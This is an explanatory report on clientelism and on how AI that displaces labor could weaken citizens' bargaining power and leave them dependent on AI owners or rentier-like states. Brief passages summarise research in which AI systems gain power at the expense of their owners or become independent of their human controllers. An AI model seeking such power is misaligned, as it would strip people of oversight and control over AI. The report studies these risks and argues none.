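# Patron-client politics and citizens who lose labor bargaining power to AI

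## What is patron-client politics?

Patron-client politics, or clientelism, is a lasting, unequal exchange of benefits for political support, in which what each side gives depends on what the other gives. The patron has more resources and gives benefits such as jobs, food, medicine or protection, expecting political support in return. The client has fewer resources and can lose the benefits by withholding that support. Newman (2025), in *Social Theory and the Sociology of Clientelism*, cites studies of such ties in ancient Rome, early modern France, Italy and much of the postcolonial world.

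In the mid-1990s, a woman called Coca lived in Villa Paraíso, a slum of some fifteen thousand people on the southern edge of Buenos Aires. She relied for medicine on Matilde, who ran a local office of the Peronist party and whom the sociologist Javier Auyero lists as a town councillor in *A rede de solução de problemas do peronismo* (2013). When Matilde needed people at a rally, Coca went. She told Auyero that nobody had to order her to go, as he reports in *The Logic of Clientelism in Argentina* (2000). She went to show gratitude, and because she knew that if she stayed away, she would be told "Go ask the person who went to the rally with you" the next time she needed something.

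Another resident, Lucía, and her household were more deeply involved. After Lucía had a stroke, Matilde got her a pension of 110 dollars a month and kept her supplied with blood-pressure medicine. Matilde's husband, an under-secretary at the municipality, got Lucía's husband a job there. Lucía, who thought of Matilde as a friend, spent almost every afternoon making puppets for a cultural centre that Matilde's family ran, and served as a block delegate for the provincial food programme.

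Requests like Coca's are common in some places. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed poor rural households in Brazil's drought-prone Northeast. In 2012, an election year, 21.3 percent of respondents asked a candidate for mayor or city council for a private benefit, and 8.6 percent made such a request the following year, when there was no election. A third of the requests concerned health care and a quarter concerned water. Politicians met about half of all the requests.

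### What the tie rests on

The standard account of patron-client ties comes from the political scientist James Scott, whose *Patron-Client Politics and Political Change in Southeast Asia* (1972) took a model that anthropologists had built in village studies and applied it to politics. His definition, which Newman still quotes, describes a "largely instrumental friendship" in which a person of higher status uses influence and resources to protect or benefit a person of lower status, who repays with general support, including personal services. Patron and client mostly have a tacit understanding, unlike a feudal lord and vassal, who had something close to a contract, and each stays on guard in case the other asks for too much. Scott thought the affection between them can be genuine, but that the tie originates in unequal power and affection often helps to legitimize the inequality.

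How unequal is it? Scott borrowed an answer from the sociologist Peter Blau. A person's dependence on a supplier varies with the gap between the value of what the supplier provides and the value of the next best alternative. In the simplest form,

D = V − A,

where D is the client's dependence, V the worth of the patron's help, and A the worth of the client's outside option, meaning what a person could live on if the present employer or patron cut them off. Suppose, with invented figures, that Matilde's medicine is worth 100 to Coca and that relatives could supply 70 of it. Coca's dependence is 30. If the relatives lose their jobs and can supply only 10, her dependence rises to 90, although Matilde gives no more than she did before.

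Something like this happened in Villa Paraíso, the slum where Auyero did his fieldwork. At the time, sixty percent of its economically active population was unemployed or underemployed, and most of those out of work had lost their jobs in the previous two years. Relatives and neighbours had always used money earned outside the slum to help each other through bad months. Once the wages stopped, that help ran short, and people turned to the municipality or the nearest party office.

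The patron depends on clients too, but that dependence is spread over many people, so Matilde could lose Coca and hardly notice. The client, by contrast, depends mostly on one person.

Low income is only part of the reason people turn to a patron. Economists call a household vulnerable when its consumption is so low or unstable that it can't absorb a shock alone, and Bobonis and colleagues stress the instability as well as the level. A family that gets by in most months may still need Matilde's help in a month when someone falls ill.

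### Four elements

Hicken (2011), in *Clientelism*, reviewed several decades of research and found no agreed definition, but four recurring elements. The first is a personal tie between two individuals. Scott's generation pictured patron and client dealing face to face; later scholars describe long chains of intermediaries, though most still find a personal relationship at each link. The second element, and the only one that every definition shares, is contingency. The patron provides benefits and the client provides support, each because the other has done so or credibly promises to. The third is hierarchy, since the patron has resources, information or prestige that the client lacks. The fourth is repetition. A bag of rice and a vote rarely change hands at the same moment, so one side has to trust the other, and people keep promises better when they expect to meet again. Repetition also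 lets each side learn whether the other is reliable, and punish it if not. Nichter (2018), in *Votes for Survival*, distinguishes "relational" clientelism, in which politicians help their supporters whenever adversity strikes, from exchanges confined to election campaigns.

Hierarchy is the most disputed of the four. In *Clientelism*, Trantidis (2025) counts businesses, unions and media owners among politicians' clients, and points out that a large donor may have more power than the politician who receives the money. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to assume that the officeholder is the stronger party. But the point hardly applies to someone in Coca's position, who has only a vote and an afternoon of time to offer.

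Scholars also disagree about how free the client is. One influential line of work holds that poor voters back a patron for fear of losing benefits. But in *Weapons of Clients*, Borges Martins da Silva (2022), who lived in a public housing project in rural Bahia, Brazil, reports that voters there could choose among competing candidates. Some, without being threatened, knowingly chose candidates they thought unreliable, because those candidates looked likely to win and having "helped" a winner gave a voter standing to ask for things later. A client may therefore comply out of gratitude, calculation or self-respect, and an observer who sees only the vote cannot tell which.

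### The contingency test

A benefit is clientelist if recipients would lose it by withholding political support. Politicians also give out many benefits without this condition, often with the next election in mind.

A programmatic benefit is one that published rules give to everyone who qualifies, whatever their politics. Hicken gives unemployment benefits in the United States as the classic example. Officials have very little discretion, or freedom to decide who receives or loses them. Spending aimed at a district, which Americans call pork, is not patron-client politics either. As Bardhan (2021) explains in *Clientelism and governance*, a member of Congress who brings a military base home cannot reserve its benefits for supporters.

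Patron-client politics overlaps with corruption but is not the same thing. Economists usually define corruption as the abuse of public office for private gain, which includes a politician trading public money for votes. It also includes a policeman demanding a bribe from a driver, but he is not acting as a patron, because he wants cash rather than political support. A charity that asks for no political support in return for its help is not a patron either, even if people come to depend on it deeply. One example is the Catholic organisation Caritas, which helped about a hundred families a month in Villa Paraíso.

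The table puts five cases through the test. The first is hypothetical, the next three come from Hicken and the last from Auyero.

| Case | If the recipient withholds support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A law pays every adult the same sum each month | The payment continues | Programmatic benefit |
| Thaksin Shinawatra promises poor rural Thais cheap health care | People who qualify keep access, even in opposition constituencies | Programmatic benefit, though meant to win votes |
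| Singapore's government counts votes by ward, roughly one apartment block, and ties housing upgrades to the result | Blocks that backed the opposition can expect to come last | Clientelism, with a group as the client |
| A stranger outside a polling station pays voters to cast a ballot already marked | The voter gets no money | One-off vote buying: contingent, but with no lasting tie |
| Cholo, a party activist, draws pay from the mayor's administration for a job he does not do, on a contract that needs Matilde's approval every three months | Matilde can let the contract lapse | Clientelism |

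Many writers call Cholo's arrangement patronage. Some use that word for clientelism in general, while others use it only for jobs and favours that come from public office.

The universal payment passes the test most easily on paper, but Bardhan notes that where courts are weak, officials can honour a legal entitlement for their own supporters and deny it to others. In Villa Paraíso, officials insisted that the food programme was impartial and that its block delegates emerged naturally from the community, yet a Peronist broker had recruited twenty of the twenty-three. In *On Domination and Inequality* (2017), a study of patronage politics in Argentina, one resident says of a welfare plan, "They cut you off," and another, "You have to do what they say." People who believe this will behave as clients whether or not the law permits anyone to cut them off. So the test applies to how officials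 actually deliver a benefit and to what recipients expect.

Gifts are harder to classify. In the 1950s, Italy's Christian Democrats gave voters in a small southern town packages of pasta, sugar and clothing just before elections. Trantidis counts this as clientelism only if the giver and receiver had some agreement. Coca's case suggests that such an agreement may be almost invisible, since neither she nor Matilde needed to state it.

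### Brokers, and ties among clients

Few patrons know all their clients. A broker is an intermediary who knows the clients, hands out the benefits and checks that clients deliver their support. Scott observed that a broker's own resource is connections. The same person can be both a patron and a broker. Matilde was a patron to Coca, but she was one of many brokers to the mayor, whose municipality supplied the food and medicine.

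Auyero found that Villa Paraíso's five brokers controlled information as well as goods. Nearly half the residents knew that the municipality gave out food parcels, but they did not know the date, which kept changing along with the procedure. They also needed a numbered ticket that the brokers held. A broker gains by becoming the only channel for such help. One broker, Juan Pisutti, offered to obtain dairy products and vegetables for the woman who ran the church soup kitchen. She already had a contact, a municipal social worker, who was indignant to learn of the offer.

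Clients in the brokers' inner circles credited the broker personally, although the state had paid. One follower insisted that Matilde had no duty to give anything out: "it is a favor." People who receive a benefit as a favour rather than a right have no court or official to appeal to when it stops. Politicians know they gain when state aid looks like a personal favour, and Scott described cabinet ministers in Malaysia who travelled the country with government cheques in hand for this reason.

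The tie between patron and client is vertical, and it tends to weaken horizontal ties among clients, such as those in a union or neighbourhood association. Suppose a hundred clients of one broker all want better terms. If one of them skips a rally, she loses her medicine and the broker loses one attendee. If all hundred skip it, the broker is in trouble with the mayor. But anyone who attends despite the boycott can expect a reward, and since there is never enough medicine, each client's gain comes partly at a neighbour's expense. Hicken argues more generally that punishing a patron takes collective action, which the organisation of clientelism makes very difficult. Marxist scholars whom Newman discusses go further and treat the rivalry over spoils as a device that keeps class conflict out of politics. Writers in the tradition of Émile Durkheim answer that the same ties join rich and poor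 and can benefit both, for instance when a patron supports a peasant family through a failed harvest.

Clients sometimes keep their horizontal ties. The president of a soccer club in Villa Paraíso told Auyero that the club had got its plot of land "through politics", because it could offer a block of votes, and that he was waiting for the next election to ask for bricks. The club's members bargained as a group, but they were still bargaining for a favour.

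Auyero also warned against exaggerating brokers' reach. Matilde, the strongest broker in the slum, had close ties to no more than a hundred people, out of more than seven thousand voters. Such a following might settle an internal party contest, but it could hardly explain why the area voted Peronist.

Historians of Rome have also argued over how much patronage decided politics. The words patron and client are Roman, and *clientela* was the bond between a powerful man and the less powerful men who attached themselves to him. He offered legal help, protection and sometimes food or money. They called at his house in the morning, accompanied him in public and supported him at elections. Freed slaves became clients of their former owners. For much of the twentieth century, many historians explained the politics of the Republic by these bonds, as if the great families could make their clients vote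 in blocs. P. A. Brunt attacked that view in a 1988 essay on *clientela*. He did not deny that the custom existed, but he doubted that it decided Roman politics. He argued that ancient writers seldom treat clients as deciding an election or a political struggle, and that a Roman could have several patrons who wanted different things.

### Work, state income and AI

The residents of Villa Paraíso turned to brokers when their wages stopped. A wage is an outside option that doesn't depend on a politician, and it gives most working people some labor bargaining power, the ability to win better terms by withholding or moving their work. Governments that depend on taxes also have reason to care about this power, because they need people to keep working and paying taxes. A rentier state needs its people less because it gets most of its income from resources, typically oil, rather than from taxing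 their work.

Advanced AI could put many more people in the residents' position. If it removed most of the demand for human work, income would flow first to AI owners, meaning the people and firms that control the leading models, the computing hardware and the income from them. Citizens might live on an AI dividend, a regular payment funded by AI profits or taxes on AI. Blau's reasoning implies that citizens would depend more on whoever pays them as their other sources of income shrank. This is an inference, because Auyero studied a slum and Scott studied Southeast Asia, and neither was considering machines that replace workers.

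Dependence alone does not make someone a client. A pensioner with no other income can still vote as she likes unless someone has both the discretion to stop her pension and a reason to use it. Patron-client politics puts at risk both accountability, which is citizens' ability to find out what power-holders do and to punish or remove them for it, and voice, which is the ability to make demands openly, alone or together, without losing one's livelihood. The question for this report is whether AI owners, or governments that depend on AI income, could become the patrons of people whose work they no longer need.

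## How does work give citizens bargaining power, and how much has AI taken away?

Matilde would hardly be affected if she lost Coca, but a factory owner would have a bigger problem if the factory's only electrician quit. The electrician knows this and can use it to bargain. Two sociologists explained the difference in the 1960s, and their explanation helps in judging recent claims that AI will take away ordinary people's political power.

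### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person powerful without saying over whom, since someone who dominates one neighbour may defer to the next. In his account, A has power over B to the extent that B depends on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. As an equation,

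P(A over B) = D(B on A),

where P is the amount of resistance that A could overcome by pressing a demand, and D is dependence. A second equation runs the other way, because A usually needs something from B too. Subtracting B's power from A's gives A's power advantage.

Emerson illustrated this with two children, A and B, who take turns because they have only each other to play with. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. B is as good a playmate as before, but A now has someone else to play with and slowly comes to dominate. A machine that can do a worker's job changes the relation between employer and worker in the same way, even if the worker is as skilled as ever.

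B could correct such an imbalance by befriending the newcomer too. The equivalent for workers would be to own the machines or rent them cheaply. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, the political scientist Carles Boix (2021) suggests that AI might make machines so cheap that anyone could set up an automated workshop, but also that high barriers to entry could leave ownership with a few very rich people. B could also join forces with others who depend on A. Emerson's example was organised labor, which works because an employer who can replace any one of a thousand workers often can't replace all of them.

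In *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964), Peter Blau, whose measure of dependence the previous section used, turned Emerson's scheme into a list of ways that people who need a service from someone can avoid giving in: they can offer something in return, find another supplier, use force or do without. If they can do none of these, they have to comply. The table applies his list to people who need an income.

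| Way to avoid complying | Worker whom several employers want | Person whose work no employer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Offer something in return | Labor | Labor is worthless; savings, property or political support may remain |
| Find another supplier | Another employer | No employer; relatives or another public programme may remain |
| Use force | Strikes, and the power of the state if a workers' party wins office | Strikes lose their effect; votes and revolt remain |
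| Do without | Live on savings between jobs | Possible only until the savings run out |

Workers who lose one job keep most of their bargaining power if other firms are hiring. A general fall in the demand for labor is much worse, because it leaves people without work that employers need or other employers to turn to, and it makes strikes useless. What they can still offer is largely political. Politicians still value a vote and an afternoon at a rally, which is what Coca had to offer.

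Blau also explained why a regular payment gives the payer more power than a gift does. People come to count on it, so stopping it feels like a punishment. He was thinking of wages. Other employers can tempt a worker with a better offer, but only the current one can take away the income the worker already lives on. An AI dividend that had arrived every month for ten years would give the same power to anyone with the discretion to stop it.

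### A wage bargain with a machine in it

Suppose a worker produces 100 for a firm and could get 20 elsewhere. The worker will refuse any wage below 20 and the firm will refuse any above 100, so the wage will fall between the two. If they split the difference, the wage is 60. If the deal then collapses, the worker's income drops from 60 to 20 and the firm loses its profit of 40. Both would lose the same amount, so neither has a power advantage.

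Now someone sells a machine that does the same job for 40. The worker still produces 100, but the firm won't pay more than 40 for it, so the wage lies between 20 and 40. If the machine's price falls to 15, the firm won't pay more than 15 and the worker won't accept less than 20. No wage suits them both. In general, a wage w has to satisfy

A ≤ w ≤ the smaller of P and M,

where A is the worker's outside option, P what the worker produces and M the cost of the machine. Once M falls below A, the wage bargain is over, and any income the former worker receives is a transfer.

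The worker is now poorer, but the machine still produces 100, of which the firm keeps 85. A government could tax the firm, pay the former worker the 60 they used to earn and leave the firm with 25. The worker would then depend on the government as much as they did on the employer, with 40 to lose in each case. But the employer also stood to lose 40, while the government would lose no production if the worker left. So the government would have a power advantage of 40 over the worker, where the employer had none, even though the worker's income would be the same.

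The example holds the outside option at 20, but the same machines would probably destroy the other jobs that make up that 20. If the outside option fell to 5, a firm could hire people for between 5 and 15. There would still be a labor market, but it would give people hardly any bargaining power. The example also assumes that the machine replaces the worker. A tool that raises what the worker produces from 100 to 150 raises the highest wage the firm could pay. The two effects may come one after the other. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sketches a simplified model in which wages rise while machines take over some tasks, then collapse before the machines have taken over the last ones. If that is right, a period of good wages is weak evidence that workers will keep their bargaining power.

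Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* that deliberate policy decisions shifted power towards employers and slowed wage growth, and that technology had little to do with it. Boix notes that union membership fell from about a third of American workers just after the Second World War to around a tenth when he was writing. In the example, laws and unions decide where the wage falls between its lower and upper limits. When those limits are 20 and 100, that decision largely determines how well the worker does. When the machine costs 15, below the lower limit, a union can bargain only over whether the firm may install it. So Bivens and Zipperer could be right about the past few decades, but we could learn little from that about an economy in which machines are cheaper than people.

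### From wages to politics

Governments need people's work too. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more inclusive and responsive largely because they relied on citizens for labor, taxes and military service.

A strike is the most direct way for workers to use the reliance of employers and governments on their labor. It works because the owner loses money while production is stopped, or because a government can't let trains and hospitals stand idle for long. If AI can do the strikers' work, both the owner and the government can wait out the strike. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage for this reason, and consumer boycotts to weaken as people have less money to spend.

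Taxes have a slower effect. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and free enough to be productive. Drago and Laine (2025) build most of their case in *The Intelligence Curse* on this. They think states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labor would remove the financial reason. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies would then resemble a rentier state, with little to gain from schools or a healthy workforce. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that economists see in many countries rich in oil or minerals. They suggest watching where governments get their money to tell whether it has begun. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue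 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Every government relies on soldiers and police as a last resort, but they can refuse to fire on a crowd that may include their relatives, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and autonomous weapons to weaken this check. Drago and Laine borrow an ancient example from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with it, in chariots, dominated. When smiths learned to work iron, rulers could arm much of the population. Power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

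These needs could disappear at different times. A government might get most of its revenue from AI companies while still relying on human soldiers, who would keep some of the leverage that taxpayers had lost.

A common reply to Drago and Laine is that some jobs will always belong to humans because customers want a human. Most parents, for instance, would prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine answer that the demand for teachers doesn't matter if nobody has a reason to fund the schools. This answer seems to underrate voting. Democracies pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. So votes can keep money flowing to people whose work nobody needs, at least while other people's work pays for it. Their argument is stronger for autocracies, and Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

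Kulveit and colleagues have a broader worry, which doesn't require anyone to be greedy. They think economies and states serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because neither works without people. AI could remove that dependence on people, which would also weaken their ability to steer. Competition would push firms and states to replace people, since any that insisted on using humans would fall behind those that didn't. AI systems might end up with the power instead of their owners.

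The part of Kulveit and colleagues' paper most relevant to patronage discusses the obvious remedy, which is for the state to tax AI and share out the money. They point out that this would solve the economic problem by making people depend on the state. Citizens would lose the influence they had as taxpayers, and the state would gain economic leverage over them. This is the same situation as in the invented example where the government pays 60, but for a whole country.

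Inequality could damage democracy well before machines replaced everyone. In *AI's Economic Peril* (2023) and a later summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), Bell and Korinek describe how inequality and a weakened democracy could reinforce each other. If AI's gains go to a few people while labor loses value, the rich gain political influence, corruption and discontent grow, and the weakened democracy is less able to tax and redistribute, so inequality rises further. They fear that a sudden shock, such as AI displacing large numbers of workers, could speed this up and leave ordinary citizens with a permanently weaker voice. They don't regard this as inevitable, and their recommendations include stronger unions and AI that assists workers instead of replacing them.

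Boix distinguishes quasi-automation, in which AI replaces everyone except very highly skilled workers, from full automation, in which it replaces everyone and all income from production goes to the owners of capital. In 2021, he thought quasi-automation was more likely. Even that would strain the twentieth-century alliance between voters, who wanted public schools and hospitals, and businesses, which accepted them because they needed healthy, trained workers. AI firms that hire only a small part of the workforce may resist paying for either, and voters without access to good jobs may stop asking for training and ask for money instead.

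### Would citizens let it happen?

Boix is nonetheless fairly hopeful about rich democracies. Politicians who ignore a large group of struggling voters risk losing the next election, so they have a reason to respond, and their response may restore support for democracy. He also points out that of the 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, half happened in countries with an income per person below $2,500 and none in a country above $10,000.

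This is good evidence that wealth protects democracy, but the rich democracies in that record also needed their citizens' work, so it can't show how a rich democracy would fare without that need. Boix acknowledges that the argument about elections has a weakness too, because it assumes that politicians answer to voters and not to donors. In the United States, the richest 0.01 percent of households gave 10 to 15 percent of all federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012. Trade unions gave roughly as much as those households in the 1980s, but only a quarter as much by 2012. Boix is more pessimistic about poorer countries, which could lose factories to automated plants in rich ones and have less money to offset the losses.

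A different objection is that people will fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He thinks they include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the slide, such as protest movements and political conflict. He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

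Jedlička is probably right that there will be conflict, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about it. But opponents of automation would need a way to win, and the arguments above describe how people lose the means to do so. A general strike against automation could succeed while most production still needed people but would achieve little afterwards, so workers who see this coming have a reason to act early.

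In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, though a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. The income workers asked for was lower by two to four percentage points of salary for each standard deviation increase in how likely they thought AI was to take their job. Jacobs can't tell which way the causation runs, but the pattern looks like the wage example, with people lowering their price when they expect a cheaper machine.

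So a generous enough payment might buy off much of the resistance that Jedlička expects. But workers who valued their jobs for purpose, company or status reacted most strongly when they expected AI to harm work in their industry, and were the quickest to conclude that the political system was rigged. Jacobs also offered people a guaranteed income, and they might answer differently about a payment that a government or company could stop.

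Even if AI makes society very rich, citizens without bargaining power could still lose their benefits. Wealth would make it cheaper to pay everyone, which removes one motive for cutting people off. But a patron who stops a benefit usually does it to punish someone, and being rich doesn't remove that motive. Drago and Laine, replying to people who expect wealth to make the loss of power unimportant, argue that one should worry about any arrangement in which one has no power, however comfortable it is.

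### What AI has done to jobs so far

All of this concerns a future in which AI has replaced most human labor, and as of late 2026 it has not come close to doing so. The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how far AI language models could do the tasks involved. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed group. The totals look somewhat better than the economy as a whole because the sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses.

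Young workers have done worse. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is now 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a shortfall of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Firms produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by pushing more of them out, and base pay has not adjusted the way employment has. People with jobs have mostly kept both the job and the pay, while those looking for a first job have lost part of their outside option. In the wage example, by contrast, a cheap machine first lowers the wage of someone who already has a job. Hiring has also slowed since 2022 for every age group, in occupations with both high and low exposure to AI. That presumably makes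 it riskier for anyone to threaten to quit, but AI is unlikely to be the main reason, since hiring has also slowed in jobs that AI can hardly do.

It isn't certain that AI caused the employment gap among young workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it did. In one comparison, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to 9 points after they adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation who had been to college. It was 8 points after they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, too small to distinguish statistically from zero. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data.

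There is also evidence that AI contributed. Young people's employment fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, but it is roughly what one would expect if some AI products replace workers, like the machine in the example, and others raise what workers can produce.

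Other researchers have found mixed results. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found in American data up to 2024 that employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. It also cites Tucker, who found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers immediately after ChatGPT's release, though part of that trend may have begun before then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention several studies from 2025 that found no widespread decline in exposed jobs, and one from 2026 that found tentative evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates in California.

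The relevant figure for the argument about taxes is labor's share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues say it is around 60 percent in the United States and has been remarkably stable for over a century. But Boix cites estimates that it fell from about 64 percent in the postwar decades to 58 percent, and that it dropped by five percentage points across 59 countries between 1975 and 2013. On either account, more than half of American income still went to people for their work, and the decline Boix describes came before ChatGPT.

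The job losses measured so far are very far from mass displacement. In Villa Paraíso, 60 percent of the people who could work had no job or too little work. In the American payroll data, the clearest losses are among people in their early twenties in the most exposed occupations. Their employment has fallen 11 percent since late 2022, and workers of that age make up less than a tenth of the sample. Most adults can still withhold their labor from someone who needs it. Drago and Laine, and Kulveit and colleagues, fear a loss of bargaining power that would take a far larger change than anyone has yet measured.

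## What would AI owners still want from people whose work they do not need?

Matilde kept Coca supplied with medicine partly because she needed people at rallies. An AI owner whose machines could do every job might need nothing from Coca, and so would have no reason to help her, even though she would depend on the owner more than she ever depended on Matilde. Patron-client politics is an exchange, so anyone who expects AI to turn citizens into clients has to explain what the clients would give in return.

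A patron's offer has an upper limit, much as a wage does. A patron will pay for someone's support only if

b ≤ the smaller of U and C,

where b is what the benefit costs the patron, U is what the support is worth and C is what it would cost to replace. Suppose a vote is worth 50 to a candidate who could win another one by advertising for 10. The candidate won't spend more than 10 on a voter's medicine. If the country stops holding real elections, U falls to zero and the medicine stops.

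### What people without jobs could offer

The table applies this test to a society in which AI does most of the work. Nobody has observed such a society, so the entries are inferences.

| What people could offer | Who would want it | What could replace it | Could people withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Politicians in competitive elections; owners who want friendly laws | Persuasion by AI; a rigged count | Yes, and a secret ballot hides it |
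| Turnout | Parties; rulers who want an election to look genuine | False figures | Yes, but officials can see who stayed at home |
| Public displays of support | Politicians; companies facing new laws | Fake accounts and crowds online | Yes, but brokers notice |
| Consent to land and power use | Firms building data centres | Legal exemptions; another site | Yes, if residents act together before construction |
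| Consumer demand | Firms that sell to the mass market | Sales to other owners and firms | Hardly, since people have to eat |
| Data | AI developers | Sensors, private archives, machine-made data | Rarely, since devices collect it during ordinary use |
| Prestige | Owners who want admirers | The esteem of other owners | Yes, though people can fake admiration |
| Public order | Governments; anyone with property to protect | Surveillance and automated policing | Yes, at great personal risk |
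| Help against rival elites | The weaker side in a power struggle | Autonomous weapons; a deal between the rivals | Yes, by staying out or changing sides |

Votes seem to be the most valuable thing these people can still offer, because a politician needs them to win a fair election, but a politician can win votes by persuasion as well as by favours. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority support for its policies and can pay to shift opinion. In this model, a single elite does best by keeping the public almost evenly divided, since a small push will then produce a majority for whatever it wants next. Cheaper persuasion through AI moves society towards that division faster. The elite still needs voters, but it spends its money on changing their minds rather than on favours.

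Consent to land and power use is the closest most citizens come to controlling something AI needs. Such control matters a great deal in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a model of bargaining between people and increasingly capable AI. In the model, a small elite that controls the computing and supply chain AI depends on stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent, even if the AI doesn't share its goals. The rest of the population has no such control. A town that refuses permission for a data centre has a little, but the company can build elsewhere, and governments may overrule the town. In the essay *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) expects governments to exempt AI firms from land-use and energy rules for fear of falling behind China.

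Carvalho also shows how the value of people's data can fade. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first studied online records of games between strong human players. It then played tens of millions of games against itself and became better than any of those players. Human writing has kept its value longer, because language models trained on the output of other models get worse. But people hand over data whenever they use the internet, and one person who stops makes no difference.

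Carvalho follows economists who think European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason, noting that heavily armed populations are no more likely to live in democracies, and gives more weight to war. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed soldiers and taxes and had to offer something in return. Under either explanation, AI could make it easier for rulers to replace what they needed from citizens. Carvalho cites research showing that Chinese local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, which then reduced unrest.

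Prestige is probably the hardest thing for a machine to supply. Roman patrons liked to have clients accompany them in public, and a very rich AI owner might too. But an owner can get this from a few hundred admirers, so wanting prestige would not give them a reason to support a whole population.

People may do better when the elite is divided. Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on rivalry between elite factions to protect their freedoms. A losing faction has good reason to offer more to more people, but it would stop needing them if the factions made peace. Carvalho fears that AI could unite the elite and lead it to abandon elections.

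### How many supporters does a ruler need?

An owner or ruler who needs a thousand supporters will treat the public very differently from one who needs half the country. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003) explains why with selectorate theory. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the theory's terms. The selectorate, S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a modern democracy, S is the electorate and the voting rules determine W. When Richard I of England died in 1199, S consisted of 197 barons and the pope.

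Leaders can spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private rewards for their coalition. Imagine two countries, Broadland and Narrowland. Each has a million adults, all of whom can vote, and a government with $1 billion a year to spend. The money would pay for a health service worth $3,000 to every adult.

Broadland's leader needs the support of 500,000 people. The billion dollars would come to $2,000 each, so they would rather have the health service. Narrowland's elections are for show, and its leader needs the support of only a thousand generals, police chiefs and data centre owners. Each of them could have a million dollars, so they prefer the cash, and the other 999,000 adults get nothing.

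The ratio W/S affects loyalty. A rival can offer supporters a large bribe to change sides, but can't credibly promise to keep them on afterwards. Once in power, the rival will choose a permanent coalition from the whole selectorate, and a defector's chance of a place in it is W/S. That is one in two in Broadland and one in a thousand in Narrowland. Suppose the rival can pay a supporter B in the first year, the present leader pays z every year, and supporters look ten years beyond the first. They stay loyal if

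11z ≥ B + 10(W/S)z.

The left side is eleven years of rewards from the present leader. The right side is the bribe plus the chance of getting the same reward from the rival multiplied by ten years of it. In Narrowland, a rival could offer a million dollars, but the leader can keep a supporter for about $91,000 a year. That takes an eleventh of the budget, and the leader can pocket the rest. If Broadland's politicians also competed only in cash, its leader would have to spend a sixth of the budget. A health service wouldn't buy this kind of loyalty in either country, because defectors could go on using it.

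The inequality simplifies a condition that *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) derives for a contest with no final round. It helps explain why a leader who cares only about keeping power would choose a small coalition and a large selectorate, as *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) points out. In practice, this means rigged elections in which everyone can vote.

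AI could push a country in that direction without changing its election law. A government that replaced soldiers, police and clerks with machines would need fewer people's cooperation, so W would shrink while S stayed the same. Money from AI would help it pay the people it still needed. Kulveit and colleagues observe that rentier states already use their wealth to keep the loyalty of social elites and the army.

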